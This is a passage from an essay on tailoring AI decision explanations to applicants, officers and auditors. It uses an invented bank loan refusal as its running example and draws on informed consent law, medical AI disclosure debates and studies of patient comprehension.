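> The applicant scored 298, below the pass mark of 320, so the recommendation is refusal. With one fewer late payment, the score would be 328. The late payments of 3 March (electricity) and 10 August (phone) are unverified and need checking against the applicant's bank statements. The score overstates risk for people who moved within the past two years, and this applicant moved 14 months ago. You can override the recommendation if you record a reason.

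The auditor gets a longer file, which begins:

> Application 20417 was decided on 1 December 2026 using version 3 of the formula. The score was 300 + 3 × 28 − 30 × 2 + 14 − 40 = 298, and the pass mark was 320. The late payments came from supplier reports of 3 March and 10 August, which were not verified. The officer accepted the recommendation after 40 seconds without opening the bank statements. This year the bank refused 41% of recent migrants and 22% of other applicants. At the same score, borrowers who had moved recently defaulted less often than others. A working copy of the formula, the test data, the officer's screen and the applicant's letter are attached.

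All three versions have to agree on the facts they share, but each can leave some things out.

| Fact | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, pass mark and result | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Late payments, with dates and sources | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Effect of removing one late payment | Needed | Needed | Can calculate it |
| Weakness of the score for recent movers | Needed | Needed | Needed, with the evidence |
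| Full formula and its version | Can be left out | Can be left out | Needed |
| Refusal rates for different groups | Can be left out | Can be left out | Needed |
| How the officer handled the file | Can be left out | Can be left out | Needed |

The bank would probably most like to cut the sentence in the applicant's letter about the score's weakness for people who moved recently. Checking that the versions agree is not enough to prevent this, because the shortened letter would not contradict the others. A reasonable rule would let the bank leave out a fact only if knowing it would not change what that reader could sensibly do next. The applicant might ask for a review because of the score's weakness, so that warning has to stay, but she can do much less with the national origin of other refused applicants.

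Two versions of an explanation can also seem to contradict each other even when both are true. Suppose the bank uses one comparison group for the applicant's letter and another for the officer's screen. The letter could give late payments as the main reason for her refusal, while the screen gives her address. She would then have good reason to suspect that the bank had misled her. The bank should use the same comparison group in both versions or state which group it used for each.

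### Choosing the easiest reader

A separate standard for each audience gives a deployer an obvious way to cheat. A bank, for example, can tell applicants who complain that they cannot understand an explanation that it was written for experts, and tell experts who complain that it is too vague that it was written for applicants.

The bank might also choose a purpose that suits itself. Langer and colleagues list acceptance among the things deployers want from explanations, and a soothing letter could achieve it. Gilpin and colleagues warn that a system can become trusted without being trustworthy, and compare this to "dark patterns", website designs that trick people into acting against their own interests. If a bank could define an adequate letter as one that reduces complaints, it could meet its own standard by hiding the false late payment.

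The law can prevent this by fixing the audiences and purposes in advance and requiring the bank to pass every test. The CJEU has partly done so by tying the explanation required under the GDPR to the affected person's ability to contest a decision. A separate standard for each audience therefore works well only if the law has a good rule for deciding which audiences count.

Deployers can also use cost as an excuse. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost and argue that an explanation is worth providing only when its total benefits to society exceed its total costs. This test is sensible for a film recommendation. But a bank should not do the calculation alone, because it pays for its explanation letters while applicants get most of the benefit.

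### When the bank does not have the evidence

The organisation that has to explain a decision may be unable to find out how it was made. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) says that companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the version of the model, its settings or the thresholds that shaped the result. Several suppliers may each hold part of the evidence, and a supplier may have updated the model before anybody complains.

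Suppose our bank buys its formula from a supplier, and in January the supplier reduces the penalty for a late payment from 30 points to 20. The applicant asks for an explanation in February. If the bank kept no record of the old version and runs her file again, it gets 318 instead of 298. It would then tell her, clearly and in good faith, that she had been 2 points short and that 2 more months at her address would have been enough, when in fact she had needed 22.

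Ignorance is a poor excuse here because the bank, unlike the applicant, chose the supplier and could have demanded records in the contract. As Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, an organisation with a duty to obtain knowledge is still responsible when it lacks that knowledge. If a supplier will not provide enough information to reconstruct a refusal, the bank should not use that supplier's system to refuse people.

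### Writing every version from the same record

Zhu, Lu and Ding of Australia's national science agency propose a design that would address several of these problems. An organisation keeps one shared record of its evidence, claims, assumptions and disagreements, and saves each version. It then uses that record to write a different explanation for each audience. In each explanation, the organisation indicates what it has simplified and where readers can find the supporting material or somebody who can help. When a claim or a piece of evidence changes, somebody has to review every explanation that depends on it.

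In one invented example, a community uses AI forecasts to choose between energy projects. The technical account includes the uncertainty in the forecasts, but the public account leaves it out. A named "explanation owner" compares both accounts with the current forecasts and corrects or withdraws the misleading one. The decision-making body then considers whether it needs to reconsider. Without a named person, the organisation could store the correct information for years and never fix the public account.

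Our bank would record the applicant's complaint about the phone bill as a dispute. If the phone company admitted its mistake, the number of late payments would drop from two to one. The explanation owner would then have to correct the letter and the officer's screen, and the bank would have to reconsider the loan. The old version would stay in the record, so an auditor could see what the bank believed when it refused the applicant and count how many other customers the same phone company had wrongly reported.

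The design's main weakness is that all the explanations can share the same mistake. Before the applicant complains, the false late payment appears in all three versions, which makes it look more credible. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, and that people scrutinising a decision as adversaries may need independent accounts. An auditor should therefore be able to collect evidence the bank did not choose, such as the phone company's own records. The applicant must also be able to add her objection without the bank's agreement.

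Zhu and colleagues examined only hypothetical cases and have not tested whether the design improves anyone's understanding. They add that a single explanation may be enough when readers have similar needs, and that existing staff and software can sometimes serve the same purpose. A small lender with a simple formula might need little more than good records and someone responsible for its letters.

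### Should one audience come first?

Separate documents remove many apparent conflicts between readers' needs. The applicant can have a short letter while the auditor has a long file, and the auditor can examine other customers' data without the bank showing it to the applicant. Serving both readers also doesn't require sacrificing accuracy, since nobody is entitled to a false explanation just because it is easier to follow.

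Some conflicts remain because they concern the system itself or the people who might exploit it. Langer and colleagues give the example of a hiring test that stops identifying good candidates once everyone knows how to beat it. An applicant's right to know why she failed can then conflict with the employer's need for a working test. They also describe an experiment in which giving people more information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. This conflict between transparency and acceptance is easier to resolve, because a company has no strong claim to acceptance that depends on people not knowing how its system works.

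The hardest conflict is over which model to use, and writing more documents will not settle it. Our bank could keep its simple formula, which an applicant can check with a calculator, or replace it with a more accurate neural network that only auditors can test properly.

People who would put the applicant first can argue that she suffers the consequences of a wrong refusal and had no say in choosing the system. The officer and the auditor are there partly to protect her, so it would be odd if their needs left her unable to protect herself. Without a rule about whose needs come first, the bank will also tend to resolve conflicts in its own favour.

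The best reply is that the decision affects other people besides the refused applicant. A more accurate model could give loans to people whom the formula would wrongly refuse, and they would rather have a loan than a clearer explanation of why they were refused. An auditor can also protect people who never complain. On this view, letting one reader veto the choice of model could harm others in the same position.

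The disagreement depends on how many wrongly refused applicants can use their letters to get the decision reversed. As an invented example, suppose that among 10,000 people who would repay a loan, the formula wrongly refuses 600 and the network 400. If the formula's clear letters help 250 people get their refusals reversed and the network's help only 20, the formula leaves 350 people wrongly refused and the network 380, so the less accurate model does slightly better. But if the formula's letters help only 50 people, 550 remain wrongly refused, and putting the applicant's understanding first would deny loans to 170 more people than using the network.

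## Whether informed consent is a sound model for AI explanations

The case for putting the applicant first draws heavily on medicine, where the person who runs a risk decides whether to accept it and has a right to the information she needs. Someone could agree with everything the courts have said about patients and still deny that it applies to a bank. A patient hears about an operation beforehand, can refuse it, and is talking to a doctor who should act in her interest, while a refused loan applicant has none of these advantages.

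### Five lessons from the clinic

Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, set out what the comparison can offer. Their team of specialists in computer science, sociology, engineering and medicine drew five lessons from the history of informed consent:

- Explaining a decision to someone is a way of respecting her, whatever else it achieves. Lawmakers who require explanations should also state what they are for.
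- Good explanations are selective. The American Medical Association tells doctors to judge how much a patient can take in at one time. AI developers should likewise write different explanations for different readers, with more detail where the risks are greater.
- Rules need support from professional norms, because people can obey a rule and defeat its purpose.
- Ideas of a good explanation change, so lawmakers should plan to revise the rules regularly.
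- Explanations affect trust in a whole field. Organisations should give them routinely, after good results as well as bad ones.

The warning about rules comes partly from the team's experience, since everyone on it had filled out a multi-page consent form at the dentist's without reading it. Hospitals often write such forms mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Menon and colleagues also cite an experiment on drafting policies for AI explanations, which found that developers could easily satisfy the wording with poor explanations. They suggest that regulators ask for evidence that users understand the explanations they receive. The rules on informed consent mostly leave understanding to informal checks.

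The advice to explain good results would help people who never receive a refusal notice. Suppose the bank approves a loan but charges more interest to borrowers with lower scores. A late payment recorded by mistake could then cost a borrower money every month, and she would have no refusal to alert her to a problem.

Menon and colleagues do not want informed consent copied exactly. It grows out of a relationship between one doctor and one patient, so it fits explanations of individual decisions better than accounts of a whole system. Medicine has regulators for the latter, and lending could too. They also admit a more serious limit. Doctors train, correct and discipline one another, which keeps the conversation with the patient going even when the consent form is useless. Computer scientists and the people who write a bank's letters have no comparable system.

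### Explanations that come after the decision

Patients consent before treatment, while the applicant gets her explanation after the bank has refused her. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, reply that consent already implies a right to a later explanation.

On the usual view, consent counts only if a competent person gives it freely and is reasonably well informed. A company that uses machine learning cannot fully inform people in advance. It can describe in general how its system works, but it may not know which data the system will rely on or what the system will infer from them. No one can explain a particular decision before the system has made it.

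Kim and Routledge conclude that consent to such a system has to rest partly on trust. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they compare a request for consent to a promise, because both invite people to rely on the company. People can reasonably do so only if they have evidence that the company will answer for what it does, such as its readiness to explain itself afterwards.

From this they derive two rights. Someone whom the system has harmed or wronged can demand a "remedial" explanation of what happened and why. Anyone whose data the company uses can ask for an "updating" explanation, so that she can decide whether to keep trusting it. They compare her to a patient who agreed to an operation but should still be able to object if researchers later want to use tissue the surgeon removed.

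Kim and Routledge use the Apple Card, a credit card launched in 2019, as their example of a remedial explanation. Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that she needed to know which features had produced the difference, because otherwise nobody could tell what the company should put right. They add that a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

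The weakest part of the argument is its dependence on consent. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an organisation does not need consent. European data protection law allows several other grounds for using personal data, and a credit bureau may score people who have never dealt with it. Under this argument, those people would have the weakest claim to an explanation, though they may need one most. Kim and Routledge also first say that a readiness to explain gives "unique" assurance, but later accept that other evidence may also be suitable. A company could also offer independent audits or guaranteed compensation.

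A simpler answer to the objection about timing is that although the letter comes after the refusal, it can still inform the applicant's next choice. Medicine also requires some disclosures that have nothing to do with consent, such as telling patients about errors after they happen. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, notes that a doctor may have to warn a patient about a drug's risks even where prescribing it does not require consent in the strict sense.

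### People who cannot refuse

One objection to the informed consent model is that a patient can decline an operation, while an applicant has no way to decline a rejection. Menon and colleagues answer that patients have fewer choices than this suggests, since anyone who wants treatment has to accept some doctor's advice. They also think people with few choices should still get information. They cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, which describes withholding information a person needs to make a considered judgment as disrespectful unless there is a compelling reason to do so.

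Respect alone, however, is a low standard for an explanation. A polite and honest letter could show the applicant respect without helping her find the false entry.

Consent can also work against the person who gives it. Kiener observes that a patient who validly consents takes on responsibility for the risks she accepted, so she has no complaint if one of them occurs and the doctor met professional norms. A bank applying the same reasoning could state on its application form that automated scoring sometimes goes wrong, ask the applicant to tick a box, and then treat the false late payment as a risk she had agreed to run. She could hardly have refused if every other lender used the same form. Lenders should therefore adopt medicine's duty to disclose material information, but should not treat an applicant's agreement as an excuse for their mistakes.

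### Lenders who owe no loyalty

One objection to borrowing informed consent from medicine is that a doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interests, while a bank lends to make money. Kim and Routledge reply that a company becomes a kind of trustee when people entrust it with their data. They compare the company to a board of directors, which manages shareholders' assets and has to keep the shareholders informed. They add that medicine took decades to build ethical institutions.

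This reply justifies duties about the applicant's data more easily than duties about the loan. The bank should keep her record accurate, but her need for money does not oblige it to lend to her. Unlike directors, who run a company for its shareholders, a bank does not score applicants for their benefit.

Yet a lack of loyalty is a reason to require more disclosure. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without mentioning that he planned to develop a commercially useful cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their medical judgment (Cohen, 2020, *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*). Requiring a bank to disclose that it wants to make money would achieve little, because everybody already knows that. But the bank's self-interest affects who should decide what its letter contains.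 The law can let doctors tailor what they say because they are meant to do it for the patient's good. A bank might use the same freedom to leave out whatever the applicant could use against it, so the law should set the letter's minimum contents and have someone outside the bank check them.

### What a doctor must say about AI

Informed consent should be easiest to apply to AI explanations in medicine itself, where patients can refuse treatment and doctors owe them loyalty. A doctor who uses AI could tell a patient that she used it, how reliable it is for someone like him, or why it gave a particular output. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether she has to tell him any of these things.

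Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the tumour. She explains the risks, including incontinence, but does not mention that an AI system suggested surgery after analysing his age, tumour size and other records. Cohen concludes that American law would generally not hold the doctor liable for leaving out the AI's role.

About half the states use the professional standard, which is based on what doctors customarily disclose, and doctors have had little time to develop a custom for a new technology. In the other states, courts focus on the treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives. The AI's suggestion is only one influence on a doctor's recommendation, along with half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the doctor's last 30 patients, and nobody expects doctors to list all of these.

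Cohen then looks for cases that might help the patient. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man asked a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated while that urologist was off duty. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the man could sue. A patient whose doctor automatically adopts the software's recommendation might similarly complain that he did not receive the doctor's own judgment. The comparison is much weaker if the doctor treats the output as one of many considerations.

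In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a surgeon's inexperience could be material to a patient's consent. The ruling might help a patient whose doctor could not have made the diagnosis without the software, although most American courts have rejected claims about inexperience. Cohen also sees a stronger case for disclosure if a hospital adopts AI to save money, or if a doctor misleads a patient who asks about it.

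Opaque systems are harder to classify. A patient would want to know that his surgeon had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Cohen thinks well-tested AI is more like aspirin, which a doctor can have good reason to trust without being able to explain how it works. This suggests that doctors should disclose their reliance on AI only when there is no good evidence that it works. But Cohen asks why lawmakers who wanted such evidence would not simply require it.

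Cohen's comparison of the software to lectures and journal articles fits a doctor who can evaluate the software's suggestion. She can read an article and notice that its patients were younger than hers, but if the software only recommends surgery, she has no evidence or reasoning to check. This part of Cohen's argument also describes existing American law, so it shows when a patient can sue, and the law may require doctors to tell patients less than a good doctor would.

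### Whether the risks of AI are material

Kiener argues for disclosure from principles that medical law already accepts. The argument has three premises:

1. A doctor must disclose a risk if its nature and likelihood make it material under the *Montgomery* test.
2. Opaque medical AI carries risks of cyberattack, bias and "mismatch", in which the software's assumptions do not fit the patient.
3. In some cases, these risks are serious and likely enough to be significant.

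Kiener argues that doctors must sometimes disclose the risks of medical AI, including a mismatch between the AI's assumptions and a patient's situation. His example is a model that rated people with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia. They did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them aggressively. The prediction could be dangerously wrong for an asthmatic patient sent home because of it.

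Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors do nothing wrong when they don't tell patients about software that supports their decisions. Kiener had warned that an attacker could invisibly alter a scan and make the software label harmless tissue as cancer. Hatherley replies that the main threat from such tampering is insurance fraud, and that even simple detectors are very good at spotting altered scans. Nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, although it has shut down operating theatres. Hatherley's argument is stronger here, because Kiener's evidence that attacks are frequent mostly concerns attacks on hospitals in general.

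Hatherley argues that doctors need not mention risks such as unreliability and bias when they are small. If a risk is substantial, the hospital should limit the software's role, fix it or stop using it, because warning patients does not make bad software acceptable. A duty to disclose might even help hospitals and developers escape blame, since they could say that the patient knew about the risk.

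The worry about blame is reasonable, but the dilemma leaves out risks that are small enough to accept and still important enough to mention. Maree Whitaker's surgeon could properly offer her an operation with a one in 14,000 risk to her good eye, but he still had to tell her about the risk. If Hatherley's dilemma applied to surgery, surgeons would not have to disclose any risk of an acceptable operation. Hatherley could answer that developers can reduce software errors by testing, while some surgical risks are unavoidable, but the errors that remain after testing may still matter to a patient.

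Suppose software for reading scans was wrong about 5% of test patients overall but 20% of those over 80. A doctor who relies on it for a man of 82 should tell him about the 20% error rate and offer to have a radiologist read the scan independently. He could do little with a general warning that AI may be biased.

### Whether the use of AI is material in itself

Some arguments for disclosure apply even if the software is safe. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning that involves AI, because they have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI will take control of important institutions. Hatherley objects that patients could then refuse any practice that raised rational concerns, including the cost controls of American health insurers. Hospitals might also have to keep duplicate scanners without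 AI. These objections defeat a general right to refuse, but a doctor can still offer a reasonable alternative when one exists.

Software can also favour particular values. IBM's Watson for Oncology prioritised treatments likely to prolong a patient's life over those likely to preserve its quality. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows what those values are can still ask what her patient wants. This is a good reason to think that telling the patient only that software was used would not protect him. He needs to hear that the recommendation puts length of life first, whether it came from software or a textbook.

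The argument from materiality comes from Jessica Findley and colleagues. They suggest that information is probably material if it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decisions, and they expect the use of AI to have that effect. Hatherley gives four replies:

- AI is like the other influences on a doctor's thinking that Cohen lists, which are not material.
- Patients' actual preferences cannot settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might reject a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality.
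- Researchers have found that people distrust algorithms they use themselves, but not that they distrust doctors who use them.
- A reasonable patient would not share this distrust, because it is an irrational bias against systems that may outperform people.

The example of the gay doctor is the most convincing, because it shows that a prejudice does not become material by being common. For the same reason, surveys of patients could not decide the question alone, even if they supplied the evidence that Hatherley found missing in 2024. The reply about irrational distrust goes too far. Rejecting software known to do better than doctors on similar patients is irrational, but a patient can reasonably ask whether anyone has checked that it does. Hatherley's replies show that a doctor's use of AI is often immaterial in itself, but they do not show that the AI's error rate is immaterial.

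### Whether proof of reliability is enough

Many people who accept a duty to disclose error rates think the duty should go no further. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands, and that rigorous testing is a better guide than theories of why they work. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it would mean more missed or mistaken diagnoses. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found no consensus. One argument they collected is that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits.

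Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical point. If E is the set of explainable algorithms and F is the set of all algorithms, then

best accuracy in E ≤ best accuracy in F

because everything in E is also in F. This is true, but hospitals choose among the few systems that somebody has built, and the best of those may be an explainable one.

Critics object that AI test results carry over to new places less well than drug trial results do. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital made many images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors who know how developers trained and tested the software can guard against such failures without an explanation of each output. Their reply seems right, and it is why the 82-year-old needs to know the error rate for his age group.

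They also compare opaque AI with idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Nobody thinks these cases make informed consent impossible, so they suspect critics of AI of applying a double standard. But a doctor who cannot say what caused an illness can usually say why she thinks the patient has it, and a doctor who has ruled out other illnesses can list them. With an opaque system, she may have no such reasons to give.

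Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor with other evidence can explain her own reasons to the patient, and that a doctor without other evidence could not assess the software's explanation anyway. The second claim is too strong. If the software's stated reason for recommending surgery was a 4-centimetre tumour, and the scan report gave 1.4 centimetres, the doctor could see the mistake even if she knew nothing else about how the software worked.

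Reliability matters most to a patient deciding whether to follow a recommendation, because he and his doctor both want it to be correct. The refused applicant is trying to show that the bank made a mistake about her, and proof that the bank's model is nearly always right would not reveal the false late payment. So even if consent never requires an account of how a treatment works, an applicant may still need the reasons for a refusal.

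### The double-standard debate

Human decisions are not transparent either. Menon and colleagues note that doctors sometimes rely on intuition, and that their explanations can be partly constructed afterwards to justify a decision. Philosophers have therefore asked whether it is fair to demand more transparency from AI. John Zerilli and colleagues raised the question in 2019, and Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended holding AI to a higher standard in 2022.

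A related dispute is whether doctors should have to disclose the biases of their software but not their own. Hatherley finds this inconsistent, but Kiener gives two reasons for treating them differently. First, patients know that doctors have prejudices but tend to overestimate machines, so they are more likely to be misled if no one tells them about the software's biases. Second, patients can blame doctors for the doctors' own biases, but may be told that they accepted the risk of bias in the software.

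Hatherley answers that experts often distrust algorithms, so doctors may be more likely to act on their own biases than on the software's. Both psychological claims may be true, but of different people, so neither is a good basis for a general rule. Ploug and Holm argue that professional training, teamwork and the threat of lawsuits already restrain doctors' biases. Hatherley replies that these restraints do not work well, and that many of them apply to AI too. For example, the company behind COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, faced lawsuits and damage to its reputation over alleged racial bias.

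A better reason to ask more of software is that developers can measure its biases. A doctor usually cannot say how much her prejudices affect her error rate, so requiring her to disclose them would produce little more than vague admissions. A widely used system can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

The charge is weak in lending. American creditors already had to give reasons when people made many of the decisions, so a bank that has to explain what its software did is meeting an old obligation.

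### Laws that require notice

Some laws now require notice that AI is involved. Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required notice when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. That rule does not cover software that only the doctor uses.

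Santangelo and colleagues distinguish these legal duties from ethical ones. They think doctors have an ethical duty to tell patients when an AI output materially shapes a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment option, but need not get a separate signature for every algorithm in the background. Patients should hear the estimate, its uncertainty and the doctor's own view, and should be able to ask for a human-only assessment without getting worse care as a result.

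The Italian rule is easier to apply than a materiality test because nobody has to judge whether the software mattered. But as hospitals use AI in more of their equipment, the notice could appear on every form, and patients may read it no more carefully than Menon and colleagues read their forms at the dentist's. The notice also leaves out how often the software is wrong and why it recommended surgery for a particular patient.

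Cohen thinks a patient whose doctor falsely denies using AI may have a good legal claim, but expects few patients to know to ask. A short notice would be an easy way to prompt them to ask, as long as hospitals cannot use it as proof that a patient accepted software the hospital had not properly tested.

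## Whether explanations give affected people understanding and a way to object

Putting the refused applicant's understanding first makes sense only if explanations help applicants understand. If almost nobody who receives a bank's letter can use it to get a wrong refusal reversed, auditors and loan officers will protect applicants better than the letter does. Doctors have had to explain risks to patients for decades, and researchers have often tested what patients understand, but they have done much less testing on people judged by AI.

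### What patients take in

In *Participants' comprehension in informed consent for clinical trials over three decades* (2015), Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to join medical trials. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 67% understood the risks and side effects, but 55% could name at least one risk. Randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment, was understood by 52%.

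The two figures about risk differ partly because they come from different sets of studies, and probably also because recalling a risk is harder than recognising one on a questionnaire. How much patients seem to understand depends partly on how researchers test them.

Better materials help people understand their choices. Decision aids are booklets, videos or websites that set out the options for a medical choice, with their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. Stacey and colleagues (2024) reviewed 209 studies of these aids in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than patients who had usual care, and were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the chances of benefit and harm.

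Another method is teach-back, in which the doctor asks the patient to repeat the information in her own words and corrects any mistakes. In *Enhancement of surgical informed consent by addition of repeat back*, Fink and colleagues (2010) tested a version on 575 surgical patients. Patients who repeated the information averaged 71% on a comprehension test, compared with 68% for the others.

That is a small gain, but teach-back also shows the doctor which patient has misunderstood while there is still time to help her. A bank that posts a letter never learns whether the applicant understood it, but it could get some of the same benefit by asking her to confirm each late payment before it decides. The applicant with the false entry would then have to look at the dates, and the bank would learn that she disputed one.

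### Disclosure and communication

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers should largely stop relying on mandated disclosure, which requires a better-informed party to give people information so that they can choose well. They think disclosure depends on too many things going right. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to explain them, and readers have to notice, understand and use them. Many people would rather not do that work. Each new disclosure looks like a small burden, but it competes for attention with all the consent forms, loan terms and privacy policies people already receive. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to demand a longer one.

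Suppose an applicant has to open the letter, read it, understand it, decide to object and follow through. If 80% of those who reach each step complete it, only about 33% of applicants (0.8⁵) complete all five.

The critique applies most clearly to disclosures that require a beginner to make a complicated choice, such as picking a mortgage. The reader of a bank's refusal letter that lists two late payments has less to work out. She already cares about the refusal, and she knows better than the bank whether she paid her phone bill. The critique is a stronger objection to general notices that an organisation uses AI, because people receive them often and can rarely act on them.

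In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that informing someone is an act of communication. It succeeds only if the speaker takes account of what the listener knows and needs, and speaks in a way she can follow and check. They object to treating information as a substance that one person can hand to another, which would mean that a hospital has done its job once the patient has the form. On their view, an unreadable form is a failure to communicate, and it does not show that informing patients is pointless.

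The results for decision aids give this view some support, since patients learn more from information designed around their choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could still answer that a law can make a hospital produce a form much more easily than it can compel a good conversation.

Researchers who run trials of medical AI often leave basic information out of their consent forms. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined 114 consent documents from an American trial registry. In 66 of them (58%), the researchers did not tell participants what type of AI they were using or what it was for. Only 34 of the trials' public registry entries (30%) left out the AI method, so some researchers disclosed more in the registry than they did to participants. The documents for 21 trials did not mention risks.

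Just 16 documents were both short and readable, and those for riskier trials were no easier to read. Su and colleagues counted a document as short if it had fewer than 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes of reading. They measured readability with the SMOG index:

SMOG = 1.0430 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291

To count as readable, a document had to score below 13 on the index, which means fewer than about three long words (those with three or more syllables) per sentence. The index does not measure whether the document is true or useful. A document could pass by leaving out the AI, and repeating the word "medicine" could worsen its score.

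These figures cover only the documents, and some researchers may have explained more in person or used a different version on site. The checklist that Su and colleagues propose as a remedy also shows why Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry about overload. It covers the AI's type, role and autonomy; its clinical, privacy and algorithmic risks; and the storage and future use of data, all within the same ten minutes.

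### What patients want to know about AI

Su and colleagues cite an American survey in which more than 80% of respondents thought they should be notified every time doctors use AI. *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI* (Park, 2024) reports a web-based experiment that asked 1,000 people in South Korea how important various facts would be to their decision about a treatment. Participants gave more weight to information about an AI tool than to similar information about a human radiologist the doctor had consulted. They also considered the AI information at least about as important as the treatment's short-term effects, which doctors routinely disclose.

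The survey answers are evidence against the claim that patients see AI as just another influence on the doctor's thinking. But respondents can easily call a fact important, and their answers do not show that knowing it would change anyone's decision.

Patients who had been through an AI-assisted procedure were more divided. *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Krogsgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports on six focus groups with 20 patients at a Danish hospital. During a colonoscopy there, software marks possible growths on a screen that the patient can watch. One patient wanted the invitation letter to mention the AI so that people could opt out. Another thought that mentioning it would only make patients wonder whether the examination would hurt more. Several wanted any written notice to be very short, and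 one suggested five lines.

The patients broadly agreed that they should be told more about AI when its consequences are greater. One said it would matter whether the software affected what the doctor removed or led to overtreatment. This view is close to the legal test of materiality, although nobody had asked the patients about the law.

Staff had told every patient about the AI, but some did not remember being told. The interviews took place an average of four weeks after the procedure, and 14 of the 20 patients had taken a sedative that can impair memory. A hospital that tells patients about AI just before or during a procedure may satisfy a disclosure rule without leaving them any better informed. The study also excluded patients whose colonoscopy suggested cancer, who might have wanted to know more.

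Gundlack, Negash and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, 2025) ran focus groups with 35 German patients and found that most held doctors responsible for decisions based on AI. The patients feared that staff would rely on AI too much and wanted to keep personal conversations with their doctors. Patients who expect a doctor to answer for the software may reasonably want less detail about how it works.

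The information people ask for is a poor guide to what they need in order to object. For example, an applicant who does not know that her record contains a false late payment has no reason to ask for its date.

### Feeling informed and being informed

People can be wrong about whether they understand an explanation, so asking them is quicker than testing them but less reliable. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training how much each input had contributed to a model's individual predictions. Participants became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested them.

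Trust is also a poor substitute for understanding. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explained a university admissions algorithm to non-experts and tested their understanding. People understood the algorithm better when they could change an applicant's details and see the result, though this took them longer. Their trust in its decisions did not depend on how well they understood it. A bank could offer applicants a similar tool, and the applicant with the false entry could remove a late payment and see her refusal change to an approval.

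There is also some evidence that explanations can help lay people reach better answers. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 online participants read extracts from radiology reports and classified each finding as normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI was confident or the participant was not.

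People whose first impression was wrong were more likely to correct it if the AI's recommendation came with an explanation, even when the recommendation was also wrong. There were only two possible answers, so a wrong recommendation matched a wrong first impression, and people had to reject both to get the right answer. Genc and colleagues had predicted this result on the theory that an explanation can expose weak reasoning. It gives some hope that applicants can catch an AI's mistakes, but the participants were judging somebody else's case with the report in front of them, and a refused applicant usually has much less to check an explanation against.

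The reader's background also matters. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported that people familiar with computing differed from others in how understandable they found an AI's explanations and how much confidence they had in them. It suggested studying such differences by giving engineers and passengers the same explanation of a self-driving car. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in explanations that contained numbers, though for different reasons. So a bank that tests a letter on its own analysts learns little about how applicants will understand it. The bank should also check whether "298 out of a required 320" makes people less willing to question the entries behind the score.

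### What legal experts made of credit explanations

One might expect lawyers to know which explanations people can use to object. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) collected questionnaires from nine experts on European data protection law and interviewed six. The experts acted as legal adviser to an invented bank and considered two refused customers, one the bank's model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had rated wrongly.

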